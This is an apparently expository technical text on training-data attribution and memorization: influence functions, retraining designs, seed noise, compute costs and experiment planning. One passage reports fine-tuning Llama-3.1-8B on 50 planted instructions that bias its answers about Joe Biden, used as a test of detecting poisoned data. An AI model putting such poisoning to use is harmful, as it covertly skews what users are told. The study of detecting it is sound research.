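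The method, called difference-in-differences, comes from economics. It compares how much the model improved on a group of training sequences with how much it improved on held-out sequences over the same period:

effect = (trained after − trained before) − (held-out after − held-out before)

Suppose the average log-likelihood per token rises from −2.80 to −2.70 on the training sequences and from −2.85 to −2.78 on the held-out ones. The gains are 0.10 and 0.07, so training on the first group raised its average log-likelihood by an estimated 0.03 per token. The two groups can start at different levels, because the method compares only their changes.

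This estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that training on a sequence has no effect before the model reaches it, which is safe if the data contain each sequence once. The second, called parallel trends, is that without training on these sequences, the model would have improved on them as much as on the held-out ones. Random selection makes this plausible, but the assumption could fail if the two sets are prepared differently. For example, if developers remove duplicates only from the training data, the model may improve on the two sets at different rates.

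The OLMo experiment gives a rough idea of how many more pairs are needed without a control run. Banaei and colleagues needed 87 pairs instead of 13 when they used the checkpoint from before mid-training as their reference, which was in effect a difference-in-differences with matched documents. Lesci and colleagues could use a checkpoint from shortly before the model trained on each group of sequences, which should reduce the noise when they measure the effect soon afterwards. This advantage shrinks over longer periods because the model learns more from other data.

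Lesci and colleagues evaluated 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. They treated all the sequences trained on between two checkpoints as one group and sampled about 100 from each group, so their results are group averages and aren't reliable for single sequences. Like Ilyas and Engstrom, they wanted to know the effect on one particular trained model, so their estimates don't show how the effect varies between seeds.

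Training on a group had stronger and longer-lasting effects in larger models, while in the smallest the effect was not detectable beyond the first checkpoint afterward. The immediate effect was larger when the learning rate was higher, as in the OLMo experiment. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the most recent groups had the largest effects. Each group had only about 100 sequences, so some of the non-significant effects may have been too small to detect rather than absent.

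### Single sequences inserted into existing checkpoints

A researcher can isolate the effect of one sequence by briefly continuing training from an existing checkpoint. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) did this with Pythia models in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on the same data in the same order, except that one copy's data included new text. Each comparison takes only a few hundred or thousand steps, so they could repeat it for different sequences without training a whole model again.

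To test a single exposure, they placed one sequence of 224 tokens in the first batch and trained for 200 steps. They then prompted the model with part of the sequence and counted how many of the following tokens it reproduced exactly, averaging over 16 sequences. With 128 sequences per batch, the largest model they tested (6.9 billion parameters) reproduced about 12 tokens at its peak, 25 to 100 steps after the exposure. It reproduced about five when the tokens in the text were shuffled.

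These conditions made memorization easier than in normal pretraining. The learning rate was about twice as high as in the original training at that point, and the inserted sequence made up a much larger share of the batch, which contained about 29,000 tokens instead of 2.1 million. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model of this size or smaller is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary long passage word for word after seeing it once.

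This is consistent with the effect of a single exposure on OLMo, because exact reproduction is a much less sensitive measure than the loss. An increase in log-probability of 0.0221 nats per token roughly doubles the probability of a 32-token passage. If that probability was one in a billion, it becomes two in a billion, and the model will still almost never produce the passage.

A 200-step continuation can't show whether an effect would survive the rest of pretraining. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) notes that the public Pythia checkpoints lack the optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of the next steps. Huang and colleagues started the single-exposure test with a new optimizer, which can make the first few batches unusually influential. For their longer experiments, they first trained on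 a million examples to rebuild a realistic optimizer state.

Their comparisons also show why reciting a passage does not prove that a model memorized it. Huang and colleagues examined passages that seemed to appear only once or twice in Pythia's training data but that the 6.9-billion-parameter model could complete exactly. Most followed a template or a predictable pattern, such as a numbered list, or were variants of more common text. Checkpoints saved before the model trained on such a passage could often already produce it or something very close. In a separate experiment with repeated insertions, the control model had never trained on the inserted passages, yet it correctly predicted about 25% of the tokens in those that the other model had apparently memorized.

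## Predicting the effect from gradients instead of retraining

Detecting the effect of one typical CIFAR-10 image by retraining could take more than a million runs, nearly all of them to average out the seed noise that comes from comparing separately trained networks. Gradient-based methods instead calculate how the result of a single training run would change if one example had slightly less weight in training.

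### A slope instead of a difference

Suppose the training program multiplies the loss of example x by a number c. Ordinary training has c = 1, and c = 0 removes x. With the seed and everything else fixed, the output is a function f(c), and the effect of x in that run is f(1) − f(0). The slope of f at c = 1 estimates this difference without a second run. If the slope is 0.0004, removing x should lower the output by about 0.0004.

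A computer can calculate this slope with the chain rule, just as it calculates gradients during training. A slope of 0.0004 is no harder to calculate than one of 0.4, even if changing the seed moves the output by 0.1.

The slope still differs between seeds, so estimating the average effect τ requires several runs. But the number of runs now depends on how much the slope varies between seeds, rather than how much the output varies. If the slope's standard deviation is three times its mean, about 71 runs (7.85 × 3²) are enough to distinguish the mean from zero with 80% power, however large σ is.

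But the researcher has to assume that f is nearly a straight line between c = 0 and c = 1. If small changes in c lead training to different solutions, f is jagged, and its slope at one point poorly predicts the effect of removing x.

### The influence function

The oldest method of this kind, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced it to deep learning in 2017. It assumes that training finds the weights θ that minimize J(θ), the average loss over N examples. At that minimum, the gradient of J is zero.

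Now subtract ε times the loss on x, ℓ_x, from the average. Setting ε = 1/N removes x. The new minimum satisfies:

∇J(θ) − ε∇ℓ_x(θ) = 0

As ε increases from zero, θ has to move to keep this equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε gives, at ε = 0:

H · dθ/dε = ∇ℓ_x, and therefore dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓ_x

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by 1/N gives the predicted change in the weights, and multiplying by the gradient of the output m gives the predicted change in the output when x is removed:

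(1/N) · ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_x(θ)

The predicted effect of having x in the data is the same number with the opposite sign.

The gradient ∇ℓ_x is the pull of x on the weights, and it is small if the model already predicts x almost perfectly. The inverse curvature H⁻¹ converts this pull into a movement of the weights. The movement is small in directions where the average loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold the weights in place. The same pull moves the weights much further in a flat direction. The gradient ∇m measures how sensitive the chosen output is to that movement.

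For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and predicts θ for every example, and the loss is half the squared error. The best θ is then the average of the data, and H is 1. If 100 measurements average 5 and one of them, x, is 15, the gradient of the loss on x is 5 − 15 = −10, so the formula predicts that removing x changes θ by −0.100. The average of the other 99 measurements is 4.899, so the actual change is −0.101.

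The effect usually shrinks as 1/N because H is an average over the examples and doesn't grow with the dataset. With ten times as much data, the effect is about a tenth as large, and detecting it by retraining takes 100 times as many runs if the seed noise stays the same.

The exception is an example x that alone determines some part of the model. The curvature along the corresponding direction in parameter space comes only from x and also shrinks as 1/N, so the two factors of 1/N cancel. This helps explain how networks can strongly memorize unusual images in datasets of 50,000 or more. But the formula is least accurate for such examples. In linear regression, the true effect of removing x is the estimate divided by 1 − q, where q is how much the model's prediction for x rises when the label of x rises by one. The error is 1% when q = 0.01, as in the example above, but the true effect is twice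 the estimate when q = 0.5.

For a language model with 124 million parameters, H would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers approximate it. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three approaches: GradSim ignores curvature and compares gradients directly, TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients, and K-FAC builds it from smaller matrices for each layer. In some directions, a neural network's loss is also flat or curves downwards, which makes the inverse of H undefined or meaningless there. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction.

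### Following an example through training

The influence function uses only the finished model, so it gives the same answer whether x appeared early or late. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the example's effect through every training step. Let r_t be the predicted change in the weights at step t if x were removed. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η and batch size B, Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a rule equivalent to:

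r_{t+1} = (I − ηH_t) r_t + (η/B)∇ℓ_x(θ_t)

H_t is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, and I is the identity matrix. The last term applies only when x is in the batch. At the end of training, multiplying r by ∇m gives the predicted change in the output.

Before x first appears, r is zero. When x appears, r becomes x's contribution to the update, with its sign reversed. Each later step shrinks or amplifies it. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the part of r along a direction with curvature 2 by 0.8, so 11% remains after ten steps. Along a direction with curvature −2, each step multiplies it by 1.2, so it grows about sixfold in ten steps. The same equation can therefore describe both forgetting and the divergence of same-seed runs.

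If training settles at a minimum, the new pulls and the shrinking eventually balance. Example x appears in a fraction B/N of the batches, so it contributes (η/N)∇ℓ_x per step on average. The shrinking balances this contribution when r = (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ_x, which is the influence function again.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this result without assuming that the network has only one best solution. Their version requires a suitably decreasing learning rate, convergence to a local minimum and some technical conditions, and it does not cover movement in perfectly flat directions. In a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. A language model whose training ends long before convergence is further from these conditions.

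### Why the predictions seemed to fail

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared influence functions with leave-one-out retraining. For a tiny network trained on measurements of iris flowers, the rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. The correlation was generally lower for larger networks. On MNIST, the Pearson correlation for the test image with the highest loss fell from 0.95 in a network with 2,600 weights to 0.24 in the much deeper ResNet-50.

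These correlations are uncertain. Each is based on only the 40 training images with the highest predicted influence, so a value of 0.24 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.51. To save compute, Basu and colleagues retrained from the finished weights for 6% of the original steps instead of starting again. They checked this shortcut against retraining from scratch and found similar correlations.

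On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. But when Basu and colleagues continued training on the full dataset for two more epochs, without removing any image, the loss on one of the two test images changed by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image. They acknowledged that their ground truth was noisy and suggested testing groups of images.

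Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the disagreement into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because full retraining begins from the initial weights, while the influence function describes a movement away from the finished ones.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the predicted weights closer to the finished ones.
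- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped early, because some of the change after further training comes from the extra steps and not from removing x.
- Linearization error comes from replacing a curve with a straight line.
- Solver error comes from approximating H⁻¹.

The first three dominated in the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the finished model would change if it had to put less weight on x while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their current values.

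They removed 20 random MNIST images, one at a time, and correlated the influence function's predictions with three measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from the initial weights | Retrained from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
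| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last column shows that the influence function approximates the PBRF well. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a response to the original formula's poor results in practice. The PBRF can help find mislabelled examples, but it differs from τ because it describes an adjustment to a finished model rather than a new training run.

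The first column is weaker evidence that influence functions fail to predict τ, because each deletion had only one retrained network and its result also included the usual drift between same-seed runs. Bae and colleagues measured the five gaps by the distance between networks' outputs, which also includes drift. Without placebo runs, they could not separate that drift from a systematic difference.

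### "Not broken, just noisy"

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that when training is noisy, one should expect even good predictions to have a low correlation with leave-one-out retraining. They describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". The test is then whether predictions match the retrained models' average.

They trained a network with three hidden layers for 580 steps to predict concrete strength, using a dataset of about 1,000 mixtures. They then removed one mixture at a time, retrained under many seeds, and compared the results for one test mixture with the predictions of unrolled differentiation. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but it rose as they averaged over more seeds, approaching 90% with hundreds of seeds.

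The original and retrained models used independently chosen seeds, so this agreement didn't depend on same-seed pairs. It also fits a simple calculation. If a perfect method reached a correlation of 0.9 with the effect averaged over 300 seeds, noise alone would reduce its correlation with single runs to about 0.12. So influence functions could predict the average effect well and still produce results like those in the table's first column.

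The experiment doesn't show that they do so in larger networks. It used a small dataset, a single test mixture and the more accurate of the two methods. If effects shrink as 1/N and seed noise stays the same, repeating the experiment with 50,000 examples would take 2,500 times as many seeds, or several hundred thousand per removed example.

### Predicting a change in spread

Gradient methods can also predict how removing an example changes the distribution of outcomes. The researcher trains models with many seeds, adds each model's predicted change to its output, and compares the distributions before and after. For photograph x in the invented four-seed example, accurate predictions would lower the two high margins and raise the two low ones, which would shrink the spread but keep the average at 1.0.

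Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions in this way to find MNIST images whose removal should reduce the variance between runs while barely changing the mean. Retraining confirmed the predicted changes.

In a separate experiment, they removed 20 random tenths of a dataset, one at a time, and retrained with 50 seeds after each removal. The removals that changed the mean most were rarely those that changed the variance most. The top 10% of the two rankings overlapped by 8% for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST, about what chance would produce. Noise probably contributed, since a variance estimated from 50 seeds has a standard error of about 20%. Of the methods compared, only unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance reasonably well.

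### One run's response

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, fixes the initial weights, data order and every other random choice, then predicts how that run would have ended with different training data. Because this removes seed noise, a perfect prediction is possible in principle.

MAGIC calculates the exact slope by working backwards through training, which gives every example's effect on one output. Following r forwards instead gives one example's effect on every output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) calls the backward result a metagradient, because it is a gradient through the whole training procedure, and extends the method to many outputs.

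To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and calculated the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. The correlation was 0.96 when they removed 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images), compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 when they removed 1% of the data used to fine-tune the language model Gemma-2B (about 3,000 of 300,000 examples). The predictions were less accurate when they removed 20% of the data, because the linear approximation was worse.

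They did not test removing single examples. A straight-line approximation should work better for a smaller change, but a correlation of 0.96 over groups of 500 can't show that it does. That correlation leaves about 8% of the variance unexplained, so if the effects of individual images add up, the typical error for a group is about 6.5 times the typical effect of one image.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in how much an example counts must not abruptly change the slope. Standard training often fails this condition, so researchers may have to modify the training process. A simpler workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and analyse only the steps that follow. This avoids the stage at which small changes cause the most divergence, but it also misses the effects of examples seen during that stage.

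The CIFAR-10 runs lasted only 600 steps. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on an 86-million-parameter language model learning arithmetic from scratch over 30,518 steps. The calculated gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per backward step. Growth at that rate would multiply it by more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed.

The real effect of removing a piece of text can't grow like this, because the runs with and without it can end up only about as far apart as two runs with different seeds. An enormous slope therefore shows that the straight-line approximation has failed. Averaging over seeds might not help, since a few enormous slopes could dominate the average.

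Limiting the gradient's size prevented the overflow, but the predictions' correlations with the retraining results were only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. Each correlation was computed from only 12 subsets, so the confidence interval for the first is wide, from roughly −0.4 to 0.7. This interval rules out the near-perfect accuracy of the shorter runs but not moderate accuracy.

MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. For a model with 152 million parameters, the median correlations in four separate 100-step stretches were between 0.86 and 0.99. Its predictions were not accurate over a 400-step stretch of the smaller model's training, although the batch size also differed.

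Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. Lee and colleagues scored the same 512-token blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings from different runs correlated at 0.09 or less. The kinds of text with extreme scores were much more consistent across runs. Worked arithmetic examples and simple number facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and similarly common among the most harmful 5%.

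Adding up these scores did not reliably predict the effect of a whole category. The average score for worked examples was close to zero, yet the model solved none of 200 test problems when retrained without them, compared with 148 after random removals of the same size.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

Panda and colleagues build training randomness into the definition of influence. They imagine training many models with x and many without it, then ask how easily a test could tell the two groups apart from an output such as the loss. If the outputs in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, a single number μ measures how easily the groups can be told apart, and it equals the separation τ/σ from membership inference.

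Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrained models, so the f-INE algorithm estimates it from one main training run and one auxiliary run. After each epoch, it compares the gradient of the test example with the gradients of two random batches, one with x added and one without it. It then subtracts a similar value computed with the auxiliary model to reduce the correlation between epochs. The values collected over training form two distributions, and f-INE calculates μ from how well a threshold separates them, using the threshold that gives the largest μ.

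Panda and colleagues report that f-INE selected similar sets of influential MNIST images across seeds, with an average overlap of 0.938 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.567 for influence functions. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on data containing 50 instructions written to make its answers about Joe Biden more negative. Across three training runs, f-INE ranked more than 60% of these instructions in its top fifth, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities.

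But f-INE never trains a model without x. It takes both distributions from models trained on all the data and changes only the batches used for the gradient comparison. Values from successive epochs of one run also can't show how the effect varies between seeds. The mathematical link between one step and the whole run gives only an upper limit on the total influence. Choosing the threshold with the largest result may exaggerate μ further.

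Stability across seeds doesn't establish accuracy either, since a score based on document length would be perfectly stable. Finding the planted instructions is better evidence of accuracy, but as with K and Søgaard's marked images, it is evidence about a kind of example rather than any single one.

### Checking predictions against retraining

Even for an accurate method, a score from one run describes only that run. The correlations between runs in Lee and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how many runs would have to be averaged to estimate τ. At a correlation of 0.09, the run-specific part of a score has a standard deviation about 3.2 times that of the part shared between runs. Detecting a typical shared effect would take about 80 runs. That is far fewer than direct retraining might need, but averaging more runs can't remove an error that the method makes under every seed.

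Only retraining can reveal such an error, and this check is easiest for groups of examples. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without all the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or fact. Where only the full model had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The highest-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but many did not contain the pattern or fact. A plausible ranking can therefore reflect some other similarity between the training text and the test.

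Predictions for single examples are harder to check, but researchers can pool them, as in LoRIF's comparison with 50 separately removed sequences. Suppose a researcher removes 1,000 examples one at a time, with separate seeds for each, and the noise in each measured effect is ten times the size of a typical true effect. Even perfect predictions would correlate with the measurements at only about 0.10. With 1,000 examples, that is more than three standard errors from zero, enough to show that the predictions contain real information. But no single measurement would be precise enough to confirm its own prediction, so trusting the prediction for a particular example would mean assuming that the method works as well for it as for the rest.

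## What a reliable comparison costs

The cost of an experiment is the number of runs multiplied by the cost of one run. For a language model, one run takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text:

operations per run ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating the gradients takes about twice as many operations. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to compare language models by total compute. By this rule, training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes 3.06 × 10²¹ operations.

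*LoRIF*'s retraining experiment was tiny by comparison. Each run passed three times through 1,024 sequences of 512 tokens, or 1.57 million tokens in all:

6 × 124 million × 1.57 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per run

The 2,550 runs therefore took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Measuring the loss on all 487 test passages added only about 5% to that total, because it needs no gradients.

The mid-training of OLMo 2 1B is far larger, with about 1.5 billion parameters and 50 billion tokens:

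6 × 1.5 billion × 50 billion = 4.5 × 10²⁰ operations per run

A design with 157 same-seed pairs needs 314 such runs, or about 1.4 × 10²³ operations.

Converting operations into GPU time requires a measured training speed. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a model of the same size on 210 billion tokens in 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, which is 2,880 GPU-hours. At that speed, 50 billion tokens take about 690 GPU-hours. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports a faster setup, in which 64 H100s trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 35 billion tokens in about 4.6 hours. At that speed, one OLMo mid-training run would take about 450 GPU-hours. At these two speeds, the 314 runs would take two to three years on an eight-GPU server.

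Image classifiers can take much less compute to train. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) describes a network that reaches 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on one A100, using 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations. Versions that reach 95% and 96% take 10.4 and 46.3 seconds.

| Training | Operations per run | Runs | Total operations | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 94% accuracy | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 314 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 17 minutes (A100) |
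| GPT-2 small, 1,024 sequences | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2,550 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | a few hours at best (H100) |
| OLMo 2 1B mid-training | 4.5 × 10²⁰ | 314 | 1.4 × 10²³ | 140,000–215,000 hours (H100) |

One OLMo mid-training run takes as many operations as 1.25 million runs of the fast classifier, which is close to the 1.35 million runs estimated earlier for detecting the effect of one typical CIFAR-10 image. If that estimate held for the fast classifier, detecting that effect would take about 1,230 A100-hours.

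Published run counts can be too low for a reliable test. Jordan calculates that confirming a 0.02-point improvement in accuracy takes 133 runs, or 7.3 minutes of training, when σ is 0.14 points. This figure equals 1.645² × (0.14/0.02)², the number of runs for a one-sided test with only 50% power against a baseline whose average is already known. A two-sided comparison of two arms with 80% power takes about 770 runs per arm, or 84 minutes in total. With a standard five-minute training run, the same comparison would take 128 hours.

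### Five designs

The table compares the main designs for an effect of τ = 0.1σ, where the size of the effect determines the number of runs.

| Design | Runs needed | Question answered | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 3,140 | Does this example have an effect, on average over seeds? | Every run has its own seed |
| Same-seed pairs | 314 if ρ = 0.9, but 3,140 if ρ = 0 | The same | The pilot's estimate of ρ holds for the main experiment |
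| Random subsets | More than 3,140, shared by all examples | What effect does each example have, averaged over versions of the other data? | Results from subsets apply to the full dataset |
| Many insertions in one run | One treated run and one control | Do examples of this kind have an effect on average in this run? | Held-out examples show how the inserted ones would have changed anyway |
| Gradient estimates | One run per seed studied | How would this run's result respond to giving the example less weight? | A small change in weight predicts complete removal |

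Gradient estimates avoid most of the training but require other computation and storage. For GPT-2 small, *LoRIF* makes one gradient pass over 232,585 blocks of text and stores a compressed result. With 16.6 GiB of storage, it then scores every block's influence on 487 passages in about 26 seconds. The scores have a mean correlation of 0.21 with the results of retraining on random subsets. Using 511 GiB raises the correlation to 0.34. A method that recalculates the gradients each time reaches 0.39 but takes 20 hours.

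These savings are greatest for large models, where checking the predictions is hardest. *LoRIF* treats repeated retraining of a 70-billion-parameter model as infeasible, and instead tests whether one more training step on the highest-scoring examples makes the target text more probable.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Both runs in a pair can start from a shared checkpoint. OLMo's mid-training already starts from a pretrained checkpoint, and repeating that pretraining would take 80 times as much compute as the mid-training. But if every pair starts from the same checkpoint, changing the seed affects only the training after it. The result then applies to models trained from that checkpoint and may not hold for a new pretraining run. Using checkpoints from several pretraining seeds restores some of the variation from pretraining.

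Another way to branch is to insert the example late in training. For each seed, the researcher trains one model up to the insertion, copies it, and finishes training with and without the example. If the insertion comes 90% of the way through, a pair takes as much compute as 1.1 full runs instead of 2, so 157 pairs take about as much as 173 full runs. The average across pairs still covers different initial weights and data orders, but it measures the example's effect only when it appears late in training.

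Repeating the example makes its effect larger. In the OLMo experiment, eight copies of an arXiv paper had 6.9 times the effect of one. If the seed noise stayed the same, detecting the effect of eight copies would take about 1/47 as many runs as detecting the effect of one. However, dividing the result by eight to estimate the effect of one copy assumes that each copy adds the same amount. That was nearly true of the loss in the OLMo experiment, but when Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted test questions with their answers, accuracy rose by about one percentage point with four copies and 19 points with 144. The average gain per copy was only about half as large with 144 copies as with four.

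Measuring a continuous output, such as a margin or log-probability, requires no extra training and usually takes fewer runs than a right-or-wrong score, though log-probability may rise without changing the model's answer. Rescaling the output can help further. Banaei and colleagues reduced the number of document pairs needed from 13 to 7 by dividing each document's gain by its estimated token-level noise. They chose this measure after writing their protocol, so a new experiment should specify it in advance.

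Smaller models take less compute to train. *Pythia* (2023) lists 510 A100-hours for its 70-million-parameter model and 72,300 for its 12-billion-parameter model. But the effect may also be smaller in smaller models. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their experiments with models of 179 million to 2.7 billion parameters and found that the effects generally grew with size. Each run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 8.4 times as much compute as a run of their smallest model. If τ/σ is 2.9 times smaller in the smallest model, that model needs 8.4 times as many runs, so using it saves no compute.

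Results from small models may also not hold for larger ones. Nezhurina and colleagues compared training datasets at four model sizes. One dataset, MixtureVitae, ranked near the bottom for models with 130 million parameters but much higher for models with 1.7 billion. If the ranking of whole datasets can change with model size, a single example's effect could easily change too.

Shorter training has a similar drawback, because accuracy varies more between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points after 64 epochs, 0.19 after 16 and 0.56 after four. A four-epoch run uses a sixteenth of the compute of a 64-epoch run but has 14 times the variance, so detecting an effect of the same size would take almost as much compute in total. Sixteen-epoch runs would reduce the total by about 60%. With either shorter recipe, the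 result applies to that recipe and not necessarily to the 64-epoch one.

Pooling examples reduces the compute needed the most, but it measures the effect of a kind of example rather than a single one, and it requires that the inserted examples not interfere with each other. To check for interference, Wei and colleagues trained three extra models, each with only one of their three categories of inserted text. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked by briefly continuing training from a checkpoint, which takes less compute but may miss interference that develops over a full run.

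### Sharing control runs

The same control runs can be reused for many examples. *LoRIF* used each seed's full-data model as the control for all 50 removals. Separate controls for each removal would have raised the total from 2,550 runs to 5,000.

Researchers can also reuse a published run as the control if they match its training recipe. Bordt and Pawelczyk used the Allen Institute's OLMo run, whose learning rate schedule was designed for much longer training. In their own run, they followed that schedule for 90,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over 10,000 more. For the control, they took the institute's checkpoint from step 90,000 and trained it through the same final 10,000 steps without the insertions. They therefore had to run only a tenth of the control's training steps themselves.

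Sharing controls makes the errors in different comparisons correlated. Suppose chance makes the control average too high by c and the averages for two treated arms too high by t₁ and t₂. The estimated effects are:

- first example: τ₁ + t₁ − c
- second example: τ₂ + t₂ − c

Both estimates contain the same error, −c. If the three averages are independent and each has variance v, each estimate has variance 2v and their covariance is v, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Pairing runs by seed cancels the noise that all runs with that seed share. If the remaining noise is independent and equally large in each run, the correlation is still 0.5.

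False alarms therefore tend to occur together. Among 50 examples with no effect, a 5% test produces 2.5 false alarms on average. But if the control average is two standard deviations too low by chance, about 11 of the 50 will appear to have a significant positive effect. A researcher who treated these results as independent could mistake an error in one control group for strong evidence about the whole set.

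Averaging over the examples doesn't remove the error from shared controls. The average of 50 estimated effects has a variance of 0.04v with separate controls and 1.02v with shared controls, so sharing makes its standard error about five times as large. However, the shared error shifts every estimate equally, so it doesn't affect comparisons between examples. *LoRIF*'s test used only the ranking of the 50 sequences for each passage, so shared controls are a good choice there.

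When the individual effects matter, the researcher can train more controls. For k treated arms with independent seeds, the most efficient control group is about √k times as large as each treated arm. With 50 examples and 2,550 runs, using 45 runs per example and 300 controls would give estimates with 36% less variance than using 50 runs in every arm, and would reduce the correlation between their errors from 0.5 to 0.13. In a deterministic same-seed design, the extra controls must be different placebo runs, because repeating a control would produce the same network.

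### A worked plan

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher wants to know whether one document, x, changes how a 124-million-parameter language model answers a question about the document's subject. Training uses 2.5 billion tokens, so a full run takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Before training anything, the researcher writes down the comparison. Document x will appear once, 90% of the way through training, and the control will have an ordinary document of the same length in its place. The output is the log-probability of one answer minus that of another, averaged over 20 fixed wordings of the question. The smallest effect worth detecting is 0.05 nats, which would move a model from an even split between the two answers to 51.2% versus 48.8%.

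The pilot uses placebo pairs. For each seed, the researcher trains one model up to the insertion point, then finishes training two copies with different ordinary documents, chosen at random. The researcher also trains one additional pair with no change in the data to check that training is deterministic.

Five seeds would be too few to estimate σ reliably. If the outputs are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ after five seeds runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. The required number of runs is proportional to σ², so its upper limit is 23 times its lower limit. The same calculation applies to s, the standard deviation of the within-pair differences. The table shows the uncertainty when the estimate from a pilot is 157 pairs.

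| Seeds in the pilot | 95% interval for σ or s, relative to the estimate | Pairs that may really be needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60–2.87 | 56–1,297 |
| 10 | 0.69–1.83 | 74–523 |
| 20 | 0.76–1.46 | 91–335 |
| 50 | 0.84–1.25 | 110–244 |

The researcher uses 20 seeds and finds σ = 0.20 and s = 0.16. The correlation follows from s² = 2σ²(1 − ρ), which gives ρ = 0.68. Its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.34 to 0.86, but the paired sample-size formula needs only s:

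n ≈ 7.85 × (0.16/0.05)² ≈ 80 pairs

The pilot may have underestimated the noise, so the researcher replaces s with 0.19, the upper limit of a one-sided 80% confidence interval. This raises the requirement to 112 pairs. The researcher adds two more to allow for estimating s in the main experiment, for a total of 114 pairs with new seeds.

Each pair takes as much compute as 1.1 full runs because its two copies share the first 90% of training. The pilot and main experiment together take as much as 147 full runs, or about 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations. At the speed of Bordt and Pawelczyk's training, that is about 420 H100-hours, though small models often use GPUs less efficiently. With the same allowance for uncertainty, an independent design would need about 700 full runs in the main experiment alone.

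Researchers must also choose the stopping rule before seeing any results. A researcher who tests five times at equal intervals, stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. This plan allows one early test, after 57 pairs, and the experiment stops there only if the estimate is more than 2.80 standard errors from zero. Otherwise, it continues to 114 pairs, where the threshold is 1.98. These thresholds keep the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%.

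Stopping early would require an estimate of about 0.06 or more, so an early result would exaggerate a true effect of 0.05. The placebo pilot may have underestimated the noise, because x's own effect can vary between seeds. The plan therefore allows one increase in the number of pairs if s exceeds 0.19 at the halfway point. The increase depends only on s, not on the average difference.

If training goes badly before the insertion, the researcher can exclude that seed without favouring either arm, because the two copies don't exist yet. After the copies are made, both stay in the analysis even if one fails, since x might have caused the failure.

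Suppose all 114 pairs give an average difference of 0.020 nats, with s = 0.17. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.012 to 0.052, so the effect is not significant. The 90% interval runs from −0.006 to 0.046. If the plan had also set 0.05 as the equivalence margin, the researcher could conclude that the average effect is smaller than 0.05 in either direction.

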